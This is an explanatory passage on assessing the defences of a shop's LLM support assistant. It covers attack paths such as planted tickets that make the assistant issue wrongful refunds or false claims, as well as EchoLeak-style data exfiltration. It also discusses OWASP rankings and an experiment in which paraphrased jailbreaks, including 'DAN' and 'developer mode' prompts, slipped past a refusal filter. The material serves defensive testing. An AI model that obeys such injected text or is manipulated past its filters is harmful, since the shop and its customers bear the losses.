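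This approach relies partly on least privilege, which means giving each component only the powers it needs. Suppose the shop has 40,000 orders worth $80 each. If the refund tool accepts any order number, an attacker who fully controls the model could in principle trigger $3.2 million in refunds. If the tool accepts only the logged-in customer's orders, an attacker with three orders can trigger at most $240. If the tool also enforces the returns policy, the attacker can get only refunds that the policy already allows.

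These limits work no matter how convincing the attack is. So does output encoding, because the browser displays a script as text even if an attacker persuaded the model to write it. Both controls also keep working when the model changes. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested seven models in the same deliberately insecure application and found that they differed substantially in how easily an attacker could misuse them. A shop that relied on a resistant model could lose that protection when it switched to another.

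Least privilege does much less to control what the assistant says in its replies. The assistant needs permission to write to customers, so a planted ticket can still make it falsely tell a customer that her warranty has expired. Neither an entitlement check in the refund tool nor output encoding will prevent that.

Some assistants also need broad access to be useful. Employees use Copilot to search their organisation's documents, which is why it could reach so much confidential data. If Microsoft had limited each search to a few folders, Copilot would have lost much of its value. The maker of such an assistant therefore has to work harder to control where the data can go.

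## Assessing the coverage of a whole application

A tool that addresses a risk in principle may still do nothing about it in a particular application, because nobody switched it on or because the attack takes a route the tool doesn't cover. To find out how well the shop is protected, an assessor has to examine the control on each of the assistant's attack paths. A control is anything meant to stop an attack or limit its damage, such as a guardrail, a check in the refund tool or a spending cap.

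### The procedure

1. List the attack paths, each with one entrance and one harm.
2. Name the control that should stop each path, or write "none".
3. Grade the evidence that the control works.
4. Switch off the controls one at a time in a test copy and repeat the attacks, to see which control does the work.
5. Record what can still go wrong and what it could cost.
6. Repeat the tests after any change to the model, the prompts or the tools.

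The shop's list has 12 items. The first nine are the text paths from three entrances (the chat box, the tickets and the order record) to three exits (the refund tool, the words of the reply and its formatting). The other three involve the underlying components. An altered model file or a flawed software package could let an outsider run commands on the server, and a flood of long messages could run up the bill for the rented model.

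The assessor should ask staff how refunds work in practice, because a general description can leave out exceptions. Suppose the shop has now added a delivery-date check to the refund tool. Staff can still approve a late refund for a faulty product by filling in an approval field on the customer's ticket, which makes the tool skip the date check. Customers can also create tickets by email or through a web form. If either route lets them fill in the approval field, an attacker can submit a ticket that bypasses the date check, so the approval path needs its own control.

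A control on an application's output can cover several attack paths. For example, a filter that removes scripts and outside images from replies works the same way whether the harmful formatting came from the chat box, a ticket or an order record. A control on any one of those inputs would cover only the text that enters there.

### Choosing a list of risks

A published list of risks helps an assessor notice paths that the shop's staff haven't thought of. Besides OWASP's Top 10, two common choices are ATLAS, a catalogue from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, and the taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They list different things:

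| List | What it contains | A planted ticket that triggers a refund |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 | Ten risks to an application, including some that need no attacker | Prompt injection, made worse by excessive agency |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' aims at each stage of an attack and the techniques they use | A series of steps: study the assistant, plant the text, get the model to call a tool, take the money |
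| NIST's taxonomy | Classes of attack, sorted by type of system, stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge | An indirect prompt injection on a system in use, by someone who can add data but can't change the model |

OWASP's list is the best starting point for the shop because it is short and includes accidents such as an invented delivery date. ATLAS is more useful once the shop has its list of paths, since a control could stop an attack at any of its steps. NIST's categories help with designing a test, because the tester must decide what the attacker can reach and how much the attacker knows.

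DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes how OWASP arranges its ten risks in three rings. The outer ring holds the entry points: prompt injection, supply chain, and data and model poisoning. The middle ring holds weaknesses that make an attack worse, such as excessive agency and improper output handling. The centre holds three harms: disclosure of sensitive information, unbounded consumption and misinformation. One attack usually passes through several rings, so an assessor who treats the ten risks as separate attacks may count the same path three times and overlook another. The centre also doesn't include paying out money, the harm that worries the shop most.

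According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the 2026 edition of the OWASP list has an appendix that maps its risks to nine other frameworks. These include ATLAS, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and NIST AI 600-1, but not the taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. An organization that reports its findings under that taxonomy would therefore have to match them to the OWASP risks itself.

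### How OWASP ranked its 2026 list

OWASP based its earlier rankings on practitioners' votes. For 2026, it also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told the security vendor ReversingLabs that classifiers had identified 6,639 records detailed enough to sort. The ranking excluded the other 1,075 (14%). Votes counted for three quarters of the 2026 ranking and incidents for one quarter.

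OWASP's announcement confirms that the project tested the vote against thousands of incidents, but doesn't give the counts or the weights. Invicti, which quotes the list itself, gives the same figures as ReversingLabs. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) also gives the 75/25 split and the 6,639 incidents, and quotes the project leaders as saying they chose the split so that "one noisy year of data" wouldn't overturn practitioners' judgement.

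Incidents had the clearest effect on misinformation, which rose from ninth place to seventh. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident record. Prompt injection came first overall, having won the vote, though Infosecurity Magazine reports that it wouldn't have made the top ten on incidents alone.

That first place is harder to explain than it looks. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged the two rankings with these weights, so that a lower score is better. Prompt injection, first in the vote and eleventh at best in the incidents, would have scored at least

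0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

Invicti says that disclosure of sensitive information is the only entry on which the vote and the incidents fully agree. If that means it placed second in both, the weighted average of its ranks would be 2, which would have put it first overall. OWASP must therefore have combined something other than ranks, perhaps shares of the vote and of the incidents, or made an exception for prompt injection. ReversingLabs reports that the 75/25 balance determined every position, which suggests that OWASP made no exception.

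The order of the list matters little to the shop. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, says that the vote shows what practitioners worry about and the incidents show what has caused harm. Neither measures how much an attack would harm a particular shop. Improper output handling came last in the 2026 list, yet it accounts for three of the assistant's 12 paths. The shop should use the list to check for gaps and set its priorities from its own possible losses.

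### Does strong defence explain the missing injections?

OWASP argues that prompt injection is rare in the incident record because "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. It calls this a defence effect. This explanation could be right, but the record could look the same if successful attacks were common but seldom reported, or if attackers did not try very often.

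The number of recorded incidents depends on all three factors:

recorded incidents = attempts × share that succeed × share recorded as prompt injection

A low count can come from a low value of any of them. In this invented example, each explanation produces ten recorded incidents:

| Explanation | Attempts | Share that succeed | Share recorded | Successful attacks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
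| Strong defence | 100,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Underreporting | 100,000 | 10% | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |
| Rarity | 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 100 | 10 |

Separating the explanations would require measuring each factor on its own. Researchers could put decoy assistants online with imitation refund tools and count the attempted attacks. A low count would suggest that attacks are rare. They could also give only half of the decoys the usual defences. If strong defence is the reason, attacks should succeed much more often on the other half. To measure underreporting, auditors could search the logs and payment records of a random sample of companies for successful injections and check how many appear in public databases.

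The available evidence gives OWASP's explanation only limited support. Guardrails stop some attacks, but in Dingeto and Leeney's tests, four products at their default thresholds caught fewer than one in ten of the planted instructions. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are improving at detecting them. Detection alone is therefore unlikely to be keeping the incident count low. Companies may also have limited what a model can do after an injection succeeds, so that it doesn't cause a reportable incident.

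Injections are also likely to be underreported. Vulnerability databases mainly list flaws in products that many organisations use, so they would seldom include a wrongful refund issued by one shop's own assistant. The shop may not notice the refund, and if it does, it has little reason to publicise it. Some injections are probably recorded under another category. For example, a classifier could reasonably file EchoLeak, the Copilot leak, under disclosure or output handling.

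The same bias may partly explain the high count for misinformation. A customer can recognise a chatbot's wrong answer and post a screenshot of it, but hardly anyone outside the company can see that a planted ticket caused a refund. OWASP discounts the low count for the other risk but accepts the high count for misinformation, although public visibility may have affected both.

OWASP's argument is also hard to refute with incident counts alone, because many recorded injections would have supported ranking the risk first, and OWASP takes the small number as a sign of good defences. Ranking the risk highly is still sensible, since nobody has shown that injections are rare or that defences stop most of them. But the incident record does not show that the shop's own defences are strong.

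### Grading the evidence

Much of the paperwork in an assessment describes controls without showing that they work. The assessor can sort it into four grades:

| Grade | What the assessor has | Example: the approval field |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed | Somebody's word, such as a maker's brochure | The developer says that only staff can approve a late refund |
| Configured | Proof that the control is switched on in the live version | The live code reads the approval field and ignores comments |
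| Tested | An attack that works without the control and fails with it | A ticket from the web form fails to approve a refund, but succeeds when the check is off |
| Tested against varied attacks | The same result for attacks that differ in more than wording | The check also holds for emailed tickets, edited tickets and tickets with attachments |

It is essential to also run the attack with the control off. If the attack still fails, the tester can't conclude anything about the control, because the attack may contain a mistake or something else may have stopped it.

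The variations a test needs depend on the control. Testing a guardrail that reads text requires new wordings, other languages, attacks spread over several messages and attackers who revise their text after each failure. Rewording the request doesn't test the delivery-date check, because the tool never reads the request. The tester should instead try dates on either side of the limit, orders with no delivery date, a refund split into small parts and two requests sent at the same moment.

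The shop should decide before testing what result would show that a defence works. For refunds, it could require that no wrongful payment goes through. For a text guardrail, it has to set a maximum success rate for attacks and allow for evaluator error. The assessor also needs to record the date and the versions of the model, prompts and tools with each grade, because the grade applies only to the system tested.

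### Switching controls off one at a time

An attack can meet several controls on its way, and a test with all of them on doesn't show which one stopped it. Suppose an attacker in the chat box has to get past an input guardrail and the delivery-date check. The shop runs the same 200 attacks four times, with these results:

| Guardrail | Date check | Wrongful refunds |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0 |
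| Off | On | 0 |
| On | Off | 30 |
| Off | Off | 120 |

The date check stops every wrongful refund by itself. The guardrail stops 90 of 120, or 75%, so it is a partial backup. If the shop had run only the first test, it might have concluded that the guardrail stopped them all and later removed the date check to simplify the refund tool.

With many controls, testing every combination takes too long. Five controls have 32 combinations and ten have 1,024. A practical compromise is to test with all controls on, all off, each one off in turn, and each one on alone, which takes 12 runs for five controls. This can miss interactions, such as two controls that are weak separately but work well together when a third is off.

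In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) used a smaller version of this design, adding controls to an unprotected target instead of removing them from a protected one. The four targets were stubs, small programs that imitate an LLM application with fixed replies. One had no defences. Another had only a refusal filter, which searched requests for eight patterns typical of known jailbreaks. A third had only budget controls: a cap on reply length, a list of permitted models containing only one model, and a limit of five requests per second from one address. The fourth had the refusal filter, the budget controls, a login for the list of tools, and a scrubber that removed passwords and personal data.

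Maiorano fixed a set of 17 probes before the first run and used them to attack each target ten times. They covered five of the ten categories in OWASP's 2025 list:

| Category | Probes | No defences | Refusal filter only | Budget controls only | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
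| System prompt leakage | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total findings | 17 | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

The scanner reported more findings than probes because it sent each probe to several addresses on the target and sometimes followed it up, so 40 findings are not 40 different flaws. The ten runs gave identical counts, as expected from programs with fixed replies, and therefore do not show how much the results would vary with a real model.

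The total falls from 40 to 25, then to 6 and 0, but this doesn't show one target getting steadily safer, because the refusal filter and the budget controls were on separate targets. The drop from 25 to 6 compares two defences and doesn't measure the effect of adding one to the other.

### How a rate limit can look like protection

The target with only budget controls had no jailbreak filter, yet the scanner found no jailbreaks on it. Maiorano attributed this to the target's limit of five requests per second. The scanner sent all its probes in one session from one address, and one probe deliberately sent ten requests within a second. Once the scanner exceeded the limit, the target rejected its later requests, including jailbreaks that would otherwise have worked, and the scanner recorded those jailbreaks as unsuccessful.

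The limit also cut off the probes for system prompt leakage and for disclosure of sensitive information. An attacker could have avoided it by sending the same messages more slowly. If all the jailbreaks, leaks and disclosures had worked as they did on the unprotected target, and the budget controls had still stopped unbounded consumption, the count would have been

12 + 9 + 6 + 3 = 30

The budget controls would then have looked worse than the refusal filter, which left 25 findings, instead of far better.

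Maiorano describes these as missing findings but not scanner errors, because the attacks did fail. That fairly describes what happened on the network, but an assessment should treat an attack that never reached its target as inconclusive and record it as "not tested" instead of zero.

The effect can be large. In a second experiment, Maiorano's test program sent 60 other prompts and their paraphrases in quick succession, and the two targets with rate limits blocked at least 98% of them. When the program paused for 300 milliseconds between requests, the target with only budget controls blocked none, and the target with the full set of defences blocked 10% of the original prompts.

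The shop can guard against this mistake by spacing out its attacks, using several test accounts and checking in the logs that each message reached the model. It can also send an ordinary question about a kettle after every few attacks. If the assistant doesn't answer, something has interrupted the test, and the shop should repeat the attacks sent since the last ordinary question it answered.

The design leaves two more results unclear. Maiorano says that excessive agency "requires the full stack", but the experiment shows only that neither the refusal filter nor the budget controls stopped it. The probes looked for lists of tools that anyone could open without a login, so a login alone would probably have stopped all six findings. The experiment also doesn't show that the scrubber works against disclosure, because the full set included the rate limit, which had already reduced disclosure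 findings to zero without the scrubber. Removing the login, the scrubber and the rate limit from the full set in turn would have settled both questions.

### The refusal filter against other prompts

The 60 prompts belonged to the same five categories as the 17 probes. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each prompt five times, which gave 300 paraphrases. Maiorano found that the refusal filter blocked 4 of the 20 original jailbreaks and 5 of their 100 paraphrases, so the block rate fell from 20% to 5%. For system prompt leakage, the filter blocked 2 of the 8 originals and none of their 40 paraphrases, so the rate fell from 25% to zero.

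These numbers are small. If the filter had blocked one leakage prompt instead of two, the fall would have been 12.5 points. Each original attack has five paraphrases, so 100 paraphrases provide less evidence than 100 separate attacks. Maiorano also told Gemini to avoid the trigger words in the originals, which are the words such a filter searches for. This made a fall almost certain, though a real attacker would also change those words to get past the filter.

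A larger drop had already occurred before any paraphrasing. The filter eliminated every jailbreak finding from the 17-probe set but let through 16 of the 20 jailbreaks in the larger set. Its eight patterns closely match the jailbreaks in the small set, which include the "DAN" prompts and a "developer mode" prompt. Someone who tested only with the small set could therefore report complete protection against jailbreaks.

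With the pauses in place, the budget controls blocked none of the original messages, so their block rate could not fall when the messages were paraphrased. Maiorano says that these controls resist rewording. A cap on length should indeed work however a message is worded, but the unchanged block rate is not evidence of that, nor does it measure how well the controls limit costs.

Maiorano also placed the full set of defences in front of a real Gemini model and got the same block rates as with the refusal filter alone. Maiorano concludes that the model's own safety training added nothing measurable on these prompts, but the evaluator may have missed some of Gemini's refusals. It counted a refusal only if the reply contained the filter's fixed phrase, "cannot help with that", or if the target returned one of two error codes. If Gemini refused in other words, the evaluator would have counted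 the attack as unblocked. Checking this would require reading the replies.

### How far the experiment applies

Maiorano is the only author, and the experiments omit five of the ten categories in OWASP's 2025 list, including misinformation and supply chain. The scanner is proprietary, although Maiorano has promised to release the targets, prompts and results so others can check the numbers. Maiorano acknowledges most of these limits and declines to give the fully defended target a score of 100%.

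None of the targets had a real document search or a tool that could move money, so the counts don't measure how much a refusal filter or a rate limit would protect the shop's assistant. The experiment is better evidence about testing, because it shows that a single total can hide which control reduced the findings. The total for the whole scanner would have hidden even more, because the scanner also ran checks for ordinary web attacks. With those included, findings fell from 78 to 37, and most of the remaining 37 were false alarms in which a detector counted the refusal message as a successful attack.

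Maiorano concludes that a company which reports coverage from a refusal filter and a fixed list of attacks is reporting "wording-coverage, not behaviour-coverage".

### Recording what remains and testing again

For each path, the shop should record which attacks still work, how often they work, the most they could cost and who has accepted that risk. It should also record paths that have no control. For example, the shop has nothing that reliably stops the assistant from repeating a false claim from an old ticket. It might accept this for now and have staff read a sample of replies each week.

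The record should also list the changes that require a new test. A new model can respond differently to every attack in words, so the shop should repeat all tests of guardrails and replies. The delivery-date check doesn't depend on the model, so a quick run of its ordinary software tests is enough. A change to the system prompt can affect replies and tool calls, even if the developer only meant to make the assistant friendlier. The maker of a rented model may update it with little notice, so the shop could run a small set of attacks every night and look for sudden changes in the results.

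Changes to the controls matter as well. Maiorano warns that a company that lifts a rate limit, perhaps for its heaviest users, may expose a disclosure problem that the limit had hidden.

A new tool usually adds paths. If the assistant is given a tool that changes delivery addresses, text from the chat box, the tickets and the order record can each lead to a stolen parcel, so the number of paths grows from 12 to 15. If four paths had strong evidence before, the share with strong evidence falls from 33% to 27% when the tool goes live, even though every existing control works as well as before.

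### Three coverage figures for the support assistant

Suppose the shop has carried out the procedure and recorded these results:

| Attack path | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chat box to wrongful refund | Delivery-date check | Tested against varied attacks |
| Ticket to wrongful refund | Approval field that only staff can fill in | Configured |
| Order record to wrongful refund | Delivery-date check | Tested against varied attacks |
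| Chat box to unauthorised promise | Output guardrail | Configured |
| Ticket to false claim in a reply | None | – |
| Order record to false claim in a reply | None | – |
| Chat box to harmful formatting | Display filter | Tested |
| Ticket to harmful formatting | Display filter | Tested |
| Order record to harmful formatting | Display filter | Tested |
| Model file to commands on the server | Loader that accepts only safetensors files | Tested against varied attacks |
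| Software package to commands on the server | Dependency scanner | Claimed |
| Message flood to a large bill | Spending cap | Tested against varied attacks |

The display filter removes an ordinary image from an outside address, so it passes the basic test. It fails the varied test because it misses a less common way of writing the same link, much as Microsoft's filter did in EchoLeak.

Ten of the 12 paths have a control, seven have a control that passed a test, and four have one that held against varied attacks. The shop could therefore report a coverage of 83%, 58% or 33%:

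- 10 / 12 ≈ 83%
- 7 / 12 ≈ 58%
- 4 / 12 ≈ 33%

Three of the ten controls have never passed a test, so the 83% isn't evidence that the controls work. The 58% is evidence that they stop at least some known attacks. The 33% is the best guide to how the assistant would fare against someone who changes an attack when it fails. A report that gives a single percentage should specify which grade of evidence that percentage requires.

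All three figures also depend on how the assessor divides the paths. If the assessor counted the three formatting paths as one because they share a filter, there would be ten paths and the figures would be 80%, 50% and 40%. The shop should decide on the list of paths before testing and divide them the same way in any assessments it compares.

### Why one refund path can outweigh the rest

A percentage of paths gives each path the same weight, although their costs can differ enormously. The shop can estimate the yearly cost of a path as

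expected loss = attempts per year × share that succeed × loss per success

Suppose the shop expects 500 attempts a year to get a late refund with a false approval, because a trick that works can spread quickly among customers. Each success costs the shop $80. Nobody has tested the approval field, so anywhere from 0% to 100% of the attempts could succeed, and the shop could lose up to $40,000 a year. It expects to lose a total of $6,000 through the other 11 paths.

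The untested refund path would cost the shop $40,000 a year if every attempt succeeded, while all the other paths together have an expected cost of $6,000. The refund path therefore costs more than the others combined if more than 15% of the attempts succeed. If half succeed, it costs $20,000 a year, or 77% of the shop's total expected loss of $26,000.

The shop could raise its coverage fastest by repairing the display filter. This would move three paths to the highest grade and lift the strictest coverage figure from 33% to 58%. Proving that the approval field holds against varied attacks would lift it only to 42%. But if the three formatting paths account for $1,500 of the expected loss a year, repairing the filter can save no more than that, while a working approval check could save $20,000.

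These estimates are rough, and the number of attempts is little more than a guess. With only 200 attempts a year, false approvals would have to succeed 37.5% of the time to cost as much as the other paths. A leak of customers' addresses might also cost the shop far more in lost trust than it has allowed for. Even without exact figures, the shop should test the approval field next, because it knows little about a path that leads directly to its money.

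The test would take an afternoon. In the test copy, a member of staff tries to fill in the approval field by submitting tickets by email and through the web form. They then request a refund for a year-old order directly from the refund tool. If the tool pays the refund, the shop should send every late refund to staff until a developer has fixed the field.
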